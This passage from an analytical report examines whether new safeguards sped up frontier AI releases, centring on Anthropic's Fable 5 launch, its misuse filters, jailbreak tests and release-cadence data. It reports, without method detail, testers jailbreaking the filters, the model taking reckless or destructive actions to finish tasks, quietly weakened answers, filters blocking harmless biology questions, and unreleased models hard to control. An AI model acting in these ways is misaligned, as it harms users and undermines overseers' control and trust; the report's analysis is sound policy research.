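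Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons changed less, and it still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. Because those protections already exist, they are less likely to delay a new model, although staff may still need time to adapt and test the classifiers.

OpenAI loosened its framework in a different way. In April 2025 it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to shifts among leading developers and gave little further argument for it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism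 of the clause at the time. The promise of public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders should be able to tell when OpenAI uses the clause. Any launch that the clause speeds up will come sooner because of a rival's release.

There is less evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that both companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds. The panel, which includes prominent critics of the industry, called this "moving the goalposts". Axios did not report Google DeepMind's or Meta's reasons, or whether each had weakened its commitment or dropped it altogether.

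### Reading a fast release after a rule has gone

If a company drops its promise to wait for a safeguard and launches without it, the company has rushed the release, because no improvement in safety made the earlier launch possible.

However, a company without a binding rule may still choose to wait for a safeguard. In that case, finishing the safeguard sooner brings the launch forward just as it would under a rule. The effect depends on whether the company would delay the launch if the safeguard weren't ready, and its written policy is only limited evidence of that.

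| The company's position | Effect of finishing safeguards sooner | How to read a fast release |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rule, and safeguards are the last thing missing | Earlier release | Possible offsetting |
| Keeps its rule, but had the safeguards ready early | None | Some other cause, such as faster research |
| Has dropped its rule and would launch anyway | None | Haste, if it skips safeguards it once required |
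| Has dropped its rule but still chooses to wait | Earlier release | Possible offsetting |

A company could also drop a rule because its safeguards had become so good that the rule seemed unnecessary, which would itself be a form of offsetting. Anthropic's reasons in February 2026 were nearly the opposite, since it worried that it could not achieve the safeguards it would need.

Anthropic's August statement fits offsetting better. A few days before OpenAI announced its new safety practices, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to Axios, the company said these safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Anthropic was openly giving its safeguards as the reason for carrying on. It might not have paused without them, though, because by then its policy required a pause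 only in the narrow cases above.

### What staff and companies have said

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by autumn 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, had trouble containing or controlling them in tests, and had struggled to make them safe enough for public release. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

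If these accounts are right, the lack of adequate safeguards is now what limits the release of the strongest models. Offsetting would then be possible, since a breakthrough in controlling the models could quickly lead to their release. The accounts aren't evidence that this has happened.

A company with a stronger internal model is also not necessarily holding it back from release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and which did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. The company had no plans to release it, so safeguards could not have brought its release forward. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell.

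Mills's sources were well placed to know how the models behaved in tests and what colleagues were arguing about, but less well placed to know what determined launch dates. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and at OpenAI the leadership makes it. A researcher may know that a model failed a safety test without knowing whether that failure, a shortage of computing power or a commercial plan delayed the launch. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, but that fear concerns future decisions and, if it came true, would mean rushed releases.

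The resignations that autumn are also mainly evidence of haste. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Fortune (2026) reported. Coxon had some authority on the pace and mood of the work, but the accusation doesn't concern any particular filter or launch. In another article, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks, who said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. We would expect these motives if competition were driving releases. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI by August, but we can't tell from a departure alone why a model came out when it did.

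Company spokespeople know the release schedule but also have a reason to present it favorably. In late summer, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments that their models were safe. In November, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This forecast isn't tied to a specific model or date, so outsiders can't yet check it. If the requirements do delay models, there will also be more delay for later safety improvements to remove.

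Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, of a recent model to improve security. This example is more specific than OpenAI's forecast, and it shows that missing safeguards can hold up a model well before anyone sets a launch date. But starting training late may not delay the release, because the company can make up the time later.

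## Did new safeguards bring forward the public release of Claude Fable 5?

New safeguards probably brought forward the release of Fable 5, perhaps by a couple of months. There is more public evidence about this release than about those of Claude Opus 4 and Astra. Before the launch, Anthropic had a model of similar ability that it would not sell to the public, and it had said which safeguards it was waiting for. It is harder to say whether the earlier release made people less safe, because that depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards.

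### From a restricted model to a public one

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a program meant to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

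Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also set a condition for wider release. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it wanted all its customers to have models of that class eventually. To do that, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model.

The trial began on April 16 with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave that model filters against high-risk cyber requests and hoped to learn from them how to release Mythos-class models broadly. On May 22, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it had not released such a model because nobody in the industry had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Six days later, when it launched Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "swift progress" and said it expected to bring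 Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks.

On June 2, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), repeated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on June 9.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5, with the safeguards on. The shared model was new and a little stronger than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic charged less than half as much for it.

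The June 2 statement is hard to reconcile with a launch seven days later. Anthropic may have meant only that it had not finished building and testing the filters. It may also have changed its view of what a launch required. On June 2 it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but by its own account the filters it launched with were not very precise.

### How the filters work and how well they held up

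Fable 5's main new safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers) and for work on building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

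Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways past the filters. It reported over 1,000 hours of this work without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, but most of the work was not done on Fable 5 itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public contest, which drew about 100,000 attempts, used Opus 4.8 with a similar set of filters. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Contestants could not run highly automated attacks or go back a step after a block, so they had fewer options than a determined attacker might.

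The UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful questions about cyberattacks. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task from start to finish. They were still testing when Anthropic launched the model. The institute described its testing window as compressed and warned against treating the time its testers needed as a measure of the filters' strength.

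Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to take both models offline, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. That is encouraging, but by then the public had had access to the model for only a few days.

### The trade Anthropic described

Filters can mistakenly let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, and reducing both errors at once takes a lot of work. Anthropic prioritized blocking dangerous requests and accepted that it would block many harmless ones too. "To release the model both safely and quickly, we've tuned these safeguards conservatively," Anthropic wrote in its launch post.

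The restrictions affected biology users most, because Anthropic blocked almost all of their questions. The reviewer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose to block hacking, even for legitimate security tests, until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

An earlier section described launching with a weaker filter than planned as haste. Fable 5 is different because Anthropic relaxed its standard for precision, accepting that the filter would block more harmless requests. That inconveniences customers but doesn't by itself help an attacker.

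In August, Anthropic estimated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that holding the model back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". The same post announced a more precise biology filter, which came out 59 days after the launch and cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85 percent. If Anthropic had required a filter that precise before launch, the public might have waited until about August.

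This is only a rough check. Anthropic might have finished the better filter sooner if the launch had depended on it, or later without feedback from real users. The estimate also compares a crude filter with a refined one, and with no new filter the model would presumably have stayed restricted for longer.

Anthropic had a reason to give this account in August, because it wanted users annoyed by blocked questions to see what the crude filter had made possible. But its staff had said much the same at launch. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quoted Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails. Penn was well placed to know the launch plans, but was also promoting the product.

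### Signs that the filters set the date

Anthropic's actions before the launch are stronger evidence than its explanations afterwards. Anthropic reported that in the month before the release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. A company has less reason to do this if it expects something else to delay the launch anyway. But Anthropic could also have moved staff to meet a fixed launch date, so this evidence is not conclusive.

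Anthropic already had cyber filters on Opus 4.7 in April and on Opus 4.8 in May, but it did not release a Mythos-class model with either set. It later compared the safeguards using an automated attacker that tried to get each model to complete short cyber tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. The release therefore seems to have required stronger safeguards than the earlier models had. However, Anthropic may have set the older filters loosely because the older models were less dangerous, so part of the improvement may come from stricter settings that it could have chosen earlier.

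The two months of restraint were also costly for Anthropic, which kept its strongest model from most paying customers and committed up to $100 million in free usage to Glasswing and other participants. That cost counts against the suspicion that the company was always going to launch at the first opportunity. The restraint also meets the condition in Trammell's theory that the developer is holding back.

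### What else changed between April and June

The most serious rival explanation is that the model itself wasn't ready. Anthropic had never planned to sell Mythos Preview to the public, and it has not said when it finished the model behind Fable 5. If it finished in late May, then even with perfect filters it could have launched in April only by releasing Mythos Preview instead.

Fable 5 was also cheaper than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $125 per million that the model wrote, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. More customers can afford a cheaper model. If the lower price reflects lower running costs, Anthropic could also serve more customers with the same computers.

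Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported in May that sceptics wondered whether Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Capacity was certainly tight in June, when the company planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity to restore it. But Anthropic launched the model and rationed access, which suggests that the shortage affected the number of users more than the release date. A worse shortage in April could still have ruled out a launch.

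Competition is a weaker explanation for the date. On June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so it could benefit from releasing while it was ahead, but it had no rival to catch up with. At launch, Fable 5 outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark Anthropic reported, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

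Anthropic also had financial considerations. Nolan noted that it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that AI companies have strong reasons to release their best models to customers, because they need close relationships with users and data on how people use the models. It also argues that Anthropic sincerely believes the safety reasons it gives, and that those reasons keep turning out to be good for business.

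Most of these commercial motives already existed in April, so they don't explain why Anthropic waited until June, but they help explain why it used better filters to launch a stronger model rather than only to make its existing models safer.

Two of the new filters also protect Anthropic's business, because they make it harder for rivals to copy Fable 5 or use it to build their own models. Anthropic justifies both on safety grounds, arguing that other developers might release powerful models without adequate safeguards. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers about frontier AI work without telling the user, and Anthropic changed this after sharp criticism. These filters would make a public launch more attractive even to a company that cared only about profit, so some of the effect of "safeguards" on the launch may have had little to do with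 public safety.

The filters were probably among the last things to be ready. Before the launch, Anthropic named them as the obstacle and moved staff to work on them, and it released the model as soon as it judged them good enough. However, the new model, the lower price and the extra capacity could each have mattered as much as the filters.

### The same model with and without its filters

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 let outsiders compare one model with and without its safeguards, which is rarely possible. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's code into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5 because the model's filters triggered consistently on tests like this and Opus 4.8 took over the work. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks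 than Opus 4.8 does. In a similar test on flaws in Chrome, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

The filters therefore seem to remove most of the model's extra value to an attacker who doesn't try to get around them. The jailbreak tests are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, and their results are less reassuring.

Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.9 percent of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, and Mythos 5 to 97.1 percent. Anthropic also found that the model underlying both versions sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. The filters do little to prevent this because they are designed to detect dangerous subjects. The safeguards therefore reduced the risk of misuse in a few areas, but the launch still exposed the public to the model's other risks.

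We can't use the comparison to judge how much harm each version has caused. Anthropic vets the organisations that get Mythos 5, while anyone can pay for Fable 5. If Fable 5 were involved in more attacks, the reason might be the number and kind of people using it.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict

The offset share compares what happened with what would have happened without the safeguards, which could plausibly have gone several ways. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much the offset share depends on which of these is assumed. It covers the twelve months after a June launch and assumes that the model causes 1 unit of harm a month if only vetted partners have it, 20 if the public has it without filters, and 3 if the public has it with filters.

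| What Anthropic would have done without the new filters | Harm without filters (H0) | Harm with filters but the same plans (H1′) | Harm with the actual June launch (H1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released the model to the public in June anyway | 240 | 36 | 36 | Offset share of 0 percent |
| Kept it restricted all year | 12 | 12 | 36 | 24 units of harm added |
| Kept it restricted for nine months, then released it | 69 | 18 | 36 | Offset share of about 35 percent |

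If Anthropic would have released the model in June even without the filters, the filters prevent 204 units of harm, and no earlier release offsets that reduction. If it would otherwise have kept the model restricted all year, launching it in June with the filters adds 24 units of harm. The offset share is undefined in the second case because H0 and H1′ are equal.

The mixed case may be the most realistic. Anthropic might have waited nine months and then released the model without the new filters because rivals had released similar models, although it never said it would do this. In that case, the June launch reduces harm from 69 units to 36. Harm would have been lower still, at 18 units, if Anthropic had both built the filters and waited.

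Anthropic assessed the launch against more than one baseline. It judged that the safeguards significantly reduced the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. It rated the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but higher than for any previous model. It used the restricted Mythos Preview as the baseline for the risk that the model might act against people's interests on its own. Public access added the dangers that the model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments, but Anthropic still rated the overall risk of this kind as very low.

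All of these judgements may be correct, but the comparison with an unfiltered release shows only that releasing the model with filters was safer than releasing it without them. Someone who read only that comparison could think it showed that the launch had made the world safer.

An unfiltered public release is the right comparison for judging whether the filters work, but not whether they sped up the release, because Anthropic had said it would not release such a model without stronger safeguards, and for two months it didn't. Without the new filters, an equally cautious Anthropic would have kept the model restricted for at least some time. By that standard, the filters probably brought the release of Fable 5 forward, and the launch added some risk in the short run.

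The size of that added risk depends partly on what defenders would have done with more time. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the rest were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. A few more months of restriction would have left fewer unpatched flaws for anyone who got past Fable 5's filters to exploit. However, if rivals had released similar models without filters within a year, as Anthropic feared they might, attackers would have gained similar abilities no matter how long Anthropic waited.

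## Are frontier models being released faster, and why?

Anthropic has clearly been releasing better models more often. Whether OpenAI and Google have sped up depends on what counts as a release, and by one reasonable count neither has since mid-2025. The industry as a whole releases models far more often than it did in 2023, partly because more companies now compete.

### What the popular tallies count

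*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter article, counts 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The count leaves out image and video models, and a family of models launched on one day counts as one release.

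SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checks a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick suggested that companies should ship faster if AI was helping them build better AI, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be speeding up. SwiftAlerts counted 44 major releases by five companies up to June 2026. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled to 6 a year, and OpenAI's had more than doubled to 5. Google's was flat until a burst in spring 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's had fallen to zero.

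Both tallies depend on the compiler's judgement of what counts as a flagship. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, yet it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both tallies list no frontier release from Meta after April 2025, although Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. SwiftAlerts counts DeepSeek's V4 but not Muse Spark, which scored higher on a broad index of capability than V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released the same month.

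Looser rules for counting releases give much higher totals. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by only four companies over eight years. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which counts every variant, listed 32 releases from OpenAI alone over 180 days ending in autumn 2026. Its total for all companies also fell by 30 percent from one month to the next, so a short series of these counts is weak evidence of a trend.

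### How new companies change the average

Suppose eight companies each release a model every 60 days, at evenly spaced times. A new model then appears every 7.5 days (60/8). If only four of those companies existed a few years earlier, and they released models on the same schedule, a new one appeared every 15 days. Through this composition effect, the industry's release rate doubles even though no company releases models more often.

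When companies release at different rates, we can add the rates:

industry releases per day = 1/gap of company A + 1/gap of company B + …

For example, one company that releases every 30 days and another that releases every 60 together produce a model every 20 days on average.

Segreto attributes the industry trend largely to a composition effect, but the article's own figures suggest that this explains only part of it. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. At those rates, the two companies together went from about 7 releases a year to about 23, while the total for all seven companies rose from 12 to about 43. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rest came from the other five companies, through both new entrants and faster releases.

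### Counts from dated releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a list of models with release dates and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table below counts a release if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same company, so the count doesn't depend on version numbers. The figures in brackets include every release in the list, even small models and minor versions. Models that a company released on the same day or on consecutive days count once.

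| Company | Year to August 13, 2024 | Year to August 13, 2025 | Year to August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 (4) | 4 (4) | 6 (10) |
| OpenAI | 3 (6) | 5 (10) | 5 (9) |
| Google | 2 (5) | 5 (11) | 3 (9) |
| DeepSeek | 2 (3) | 3 (4) | 5 (5) |
| Meta | 2 (2) | 1 (3) | 3 (3) |

In the last of these years, Anthropic set a new company record every 61 days on average, down from 91 the year before. OpenAI kept the same pace and Google slowed down. Including minor versions makes Anthropic's recent speed-up look much larger but doesn't change the findings for OpenAI or Google. DeepSeek and Meta both released more record-setting models than the year before, although SwiftAlerts found that they weren't accelerating.

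These counts are small, and a fraction of a point can change them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, doesn't count because it scored 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a higher-compute version of an earlier model. Leaving out the Pro versions raises OpenAI's count from 4 releases to 5. The list also omits some models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

Counting only whole version numbers gives a much slower pace of releases. Anthropic took 448 days to get from Claude 3 to Claude 4, and another 383 to reach Claude Fable 5. Google has released a new generation about once a year. It took 364 days to get from Gemini 1 to Gemini 2 and 342 days from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and was selling Gemini 4 by November 2026 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's pace has changed more. It took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but had reached GPT-6.2 fifteen months later.

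Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August 2026, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 by early December. Each was the strongest public Claude model yet on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic thus set three records in the six months after Fable 5, the same pace as in the year to August.

### How much each release adds

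ECI scores help to tell faster progress from smaller steps. The next table uses the record-setting releases from the first one.

| Company | Points gained, year to August 2025 | Points per release | Points gained, year to August 2026 | Points per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | 21.0 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Google | 18.7 | 3.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek | 17.4 | 5.8 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
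| Meta | 4.1 | 4.1 | 22.1 | 7.4 |

Anthropic made more progress than in the previous year and also divided it into somewhat smaller steps. It released 50 percent more record-setting models and gained 25 percent more points. If it had spread only the previous year's progress over its six releases, each would have added 2.4 points instead of 3.0. DeepSeek released more models but made less total progress, so its apparent speed-up came entirely from smaller steps. OpenAI's earlier year is hard to beat because it includes the company's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

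In the year to August 2024, 4 releases beat every earlier model from any company. There were 6 such releases the next year and 7 the year after. A new best model therefore arrived about every 52 days in the latest year, far less often than the one flagship every 8 days that Segreto reports.

Epoch AI found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. On this measure, the frontier sped up once, in 2024, and then improved at a constant rate up to June 2026, while the number of releases continued to grow.

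Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Epoch's 90 percent ranges for Opus 4.6 (153.3 to 156.6) and Opus 4.7 (154.1 to 157.7) overlap, so Opus 4.7 may not be better. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic point that no scale of AI ability has equal units, so a rise from 155 to 158 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 130 to 133. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the measures showing faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so newer scores may not be comparable with older ones.

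### Faster research at Anthropic

Progress in algorithms is probably the main reason Anthropic has sped up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). The loss stayed at 0.279 for three models released between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2.

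Bigger training runs don't seem to explain the improvement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. 机器之心 reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Anthropic's account has some outside support. Researchers from METR, the external evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and came to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent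 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the work.

Public scores alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. But if the second period ends with Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the rate is about 16. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public scores could reflect a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

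*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This explanation fits the public data well and doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also considered that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have trained an unusually large model. METR's finding on compute counts against an unusually large model as the explanation for the whole trend.

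### How much AI-written code contributes

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this would require researchers to get far more done. Capability grows through both more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain.

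Other estimates are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering has sped up 1.6 times but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is one part of the work. Thomas Kwa likewise argues that a large rise in code output doesn't mean research has sped up as much. If coding takes half of a project's time and the rest can't go faster, even instant coding would only halve the total time.

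Computing power for experiments may deserve some of the credit that METR gives to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by about 46 percent, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

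The dispute matters a great deal for forecasts of AI progress but less for offsetting, because none of these causes is a safeguard.

### Smaller updates and competition

A company can also release more often by improving the later stages of training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, so the underlying text predictor did not measurably improve, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Most of that gain must have come after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

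Segreto argues that part of the recent speed-up was a one-time change, as companies stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began selling intermediate versions. The steady yearly release of new Gemini generations fits this explanation. A one-time change can't keep halving the gap between releases, so Segreto's extrapolation to a new frontier model every day by about 2029 is not a good forecast, and Segreto is also suspicious of it.

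Competition gives every company a reason to sell those intermediate versions. Segreto claims that a company that slowed down would lose customers within a quarter, but gives no data for this. If rivals' launches were driving the dates, we would expect releases to bunch together. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on February 5, 2026, but their release dates over the year to August 2026 show no sign of bunching. Epoch lists 10 release days for Anthropic and 9 for OpenAI in that period. If the dates were random, we would expect between three and four cases of an Anthropic release and an OpenAI release falling within a week of each other, and there were only two. Competition could still have raised the pace of both companies throughout the year, which this check would not detect.

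### Release cadence and offsetting

Safeguards probably brought the release of Fable 5 forward by a couple of months, but counting releases would not show this. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 on August 9 instead of June 9 and changed nothing else, Opus 5 would have set a company record in July and Fable 5 another in August. Anthropic's count of record-setting releases for the year would have risen from 6 to 7, even though its strongest model came out later.

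Steady offsetting can also leave the gaps between releases unchanged. If better safeguards let a company release three models 30 days earlier, on days 70, 170 and 270 instead of days 100, 200 and 300, the releases are still 100 days apart. Only the wait before the first release gets shorter.

Faster releases are equally poor evidence that offsetting has occurred. The gap between Anthropic's record-setting releases had already fallen from 125 days to 87 before it introduced its ASL-3 protections with Opus 4 in May 2025. The next three gaps were 75, 55 and 56 days. Having the safeguards in place may have made later launches easier, but faster research would also shorten the gaps.

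The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is more informative. 机器之心 reported AECI figures showing Anthropic's internal model about 1 point ahead of its strongest public release in August 2026 and about 7 points ahead in November. If better safeguards were letting Anthropic release its strongest models sooner, we would expect this gap to shrink. Instead, research seems to have outpaced releases. But two monthly figures are weak evidence, and Anthropic trains some models that it never intends to sell.

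Safety concerns may also slow the next few releases. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to focus on security and alignment research. A longer gap between releases in 2027 could reflect that decision. But Anthropic could also fill the gap with updates to existing models, in which case a count of releases would show no slowdown.

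Release counts are better for measuring how much work each year's launches create. Anthropic had ten release days in Epoch's list in the year to August 2026, up from four the year before. Even if each release is a smaller step, the company's staff and external evaluators have had more models to test and less time between them.

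## Has safety testing before release become shorter?

Outside testers get less time with a new model than they did in 2023. OpenAI spent months on outside tests of GPT-4, whereas most of the testing windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed since late 2024 lasted between three days and three weeks. The decline hasn't been steady, and at least one evaluator has recently had more time than before. Safeguards don't seem to be the main cause, because some of the shortest windows are for tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own, and misuse filters do little to prevent that.

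### From six months to a few days

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to attack GPT-4 and report what they found, a practice called red-teaming. It released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. The Financial Times reported that the testing lasted six months. Neither figure measures how long any one expert had with the model, which OpenAI did not state.

Outside red-teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before OpenAI launched the model on May 13, and continued until late June. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its own tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers started with early versions while the company's staff tested a nearly finished model. The length of testing before the launch therefore depends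 on which tests we count.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older, weaker models. In those tests, staff train a model further on specialised data to find out how dangerous it could become if misused.

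A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved before the model is final. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, and that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The newspaper's sources knew their own working conditions, but not every tester was limited to "days". METR worked on o3 for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. The sources blamed competitors, which suggests that testing was rushed, and The Decoder mentions no new safeguard that had made the missing tests unnecessary.

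### The disclosed windows

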